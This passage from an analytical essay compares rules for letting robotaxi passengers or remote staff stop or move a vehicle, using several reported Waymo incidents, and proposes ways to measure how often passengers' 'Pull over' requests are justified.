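The procedure may also be slow for a real patient. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on a six-minute trip in Los Angeles. An agent repeatedly tried to wake him through the speakers, then called 911, and firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the trip ended. He was fine, but if his heart had stopped, help would have come too late. David Margines of Waymo argues that its vehicles can be safer in an emergency than a taxi whose driver may not know what to do. That may be true when an agent notices quickly, but almost any taxi driver could have shaken Kasendar awake.

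### Four rules, six cases

The table shows what would probably have happened in these cases under each of four simple rules, assuming the vehicle followed the rule and its software, staff and waiting times stayed the same.

| Case | Always stop when in doubt | Passenger decides | Passenger may stop but not force "go" | Remote person decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slade on the closed freeway | Bad if the software has no doubt | Good if "stop" works at once | Good if "stop" works at once | Bad, because help comes too late |
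| Johnson among the cones | Blocks a lane, but the crew can reach the vehicle | Good if he tells it to stay put | Good if he tells it to stay put | Bad, because the advice was wrong |
| Fulop under attack | Bad, because he stays trapped | He escapes, but may injure someone | Bad, because he stays trapped | Bad, because staff wouldn't move the vehicle |
| Sorman-Nilsson surrounded | Acceptable to him | Acceptable, since he chose to wait | Acceptable to him | Probably acceptable |
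| Woman in labour, already bound for hospital | Bad if it stops far from help | Usually good | Usually good, as the vehicle is already going there | Good if an agent answers quickly |
| Passenger who doesn't wake | Leaves a patient waiting | No decision | No decision | Gets help, usually unnecessarily |

Every rule gives at least one bad result or no result. Stopping when in doubt would have helped Slade only if the software had registered uncertainty about the lane. If it had detected the closure and the vehicle had entered anyway to avoid another hazard, which is the other cause Waymo gave NHTSA, a strict stopping rule might have kept him out of the closed lane.

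Letting the passenger decide is a worse option than it looks in the table. Fulop's attacker had drawn a crowd, and a frightened passenger who ordered the vehicle forward could have driven it into those people. Griffith also mentions an empty Waymo in Austin that stopped under a railway crossing gate, just short of the tracks, before a train sped past. A passenger who panicked at the gate and forced the car to go could have put it in front of the train.

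Allowing only "stop" prevents those two accidents and still helps Slade. This is consistent with the earlier calculation on "stop" and "go", in which a passenger who wants to stop can be much less accurate if stopping does little harm. The attack on Fulop is an exception included in that calculation, because staying put had become dangerous.

How much remote staff can help depends largely on how much time there is. Slade had about 20 seconds, so only a control within his reach could have helped. Fulop had six minutes and was already talking to Waymo's staff. They might have ended the attack sooner if they had been allowed to do more, such as approve a slow move when the path was clear. They would still have needed reliable video of where everyone was standing.

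### Why the cases can't give a rate

The passenger was right in most of these cases, but that doesn't mean passengers are usually right. Conflicts that end well rarely make the news. For example, a passenger may tell the vehicle to go while it waits for a cyclist she hasn't seen, and never learn that she was wrong. Or she may press "Pull over" for no good reason, and the vehicle parks and she gets out.

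Suppose 1,000 passengers disagree with their vehicles about safety, and the passenger is right in 100 cases and the vehicle in 900. If the news covers one in 10 of the first group and one in 300 of the second, it will carry 10 stories in which the passenger was right and three in which the vehicle was. Readers would conclude that passengers are right 77% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. These numbers are invented. The real figure could just as well be much higher than 10%, and readers couldn't tell from the stories alone.

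Individual cases do show that some kinds of failure happen. Fulop's case shows that a rule designed to protect people outside the vehicle can trap the people inside, even if this happens on only one trip in several million.

### Measuring passengers' judgement

Researchers could test passengers' judgement directly by taking volunteers around a closed track in an automated vehicle. The vehicle would sometimes make a staged mistake, such as heading for a closed lane, and sometimes do something safe that looks alarming, such as passing close to a parked truck. Researchers would record who pressed "stop", how quickly, and how often the press was justified. Offering half the volunteers a bonus for arriving early would show how much haste affects their judgement. However, volunteers would know that the researchers would protect them from serious harm, so they may tolerate more danger than they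 would on a real freeway.

Interviews with Tesla drivers, such as those by Nordhoff and De Winter, are a poor substitute for interviews with automated taxi passengers, because a driver can take the wheel and correct a mistake, while a taxi passenger has to decide whether stopping would be better than carrying on without knowing how good the stop will be.

Operators could provide evidence from real trips. Waymo creates a record of every contact with its support staff and sorts the records by type of problem, which also lets it monitor trends. The Los Angeles Times reports that robotaxi companies don't publish statistics on sleeping passengers or emergencies during trips. Useful releases would include:

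- "Pull over" requests per million trips, with the share that passengers cancelled and the time until the vehicle stopped
- Requests to move off that the vehicle or staff refused, and whether anyone outside was in the vehicle's path
- Waiting times for urgent calls, including the longest ones, since an average would hide a passenger who got no answer
- Calls about unresponsive passengers, the time before staff called 911, and how many needed treatment

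A button press doesn't show why the passenger wanted to stop. Most people who press "Pull over" have probably spotted a friend, changed their plans or decided to walk the last block. An on-screen question afterwards, with "I felt unsafe" as one of the answers, would separate most of those presses from the ones made out of fear. Some frightened passengers would ignore the question, so the company should also count presses made shortly before a call to support or 911.

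Independent reviewers could then watch the recording up to each press and judge whether the passenger had good reason, before seeing what happened next. If they knew the outcome, a lucky escape would make a bad decision look sensible. A random sample of 200 presses would estimate the share made with good reason to within about 7 percentage points. In the earlier calculation, honouring every "stop" was worthwhile if about 1 in 100 were made in response to a real hazard and stopping did no harm. If reviewers found no real hazard in 300 randomly chosen presses, they could be 95% confident that the true share was below about 1 in 100.
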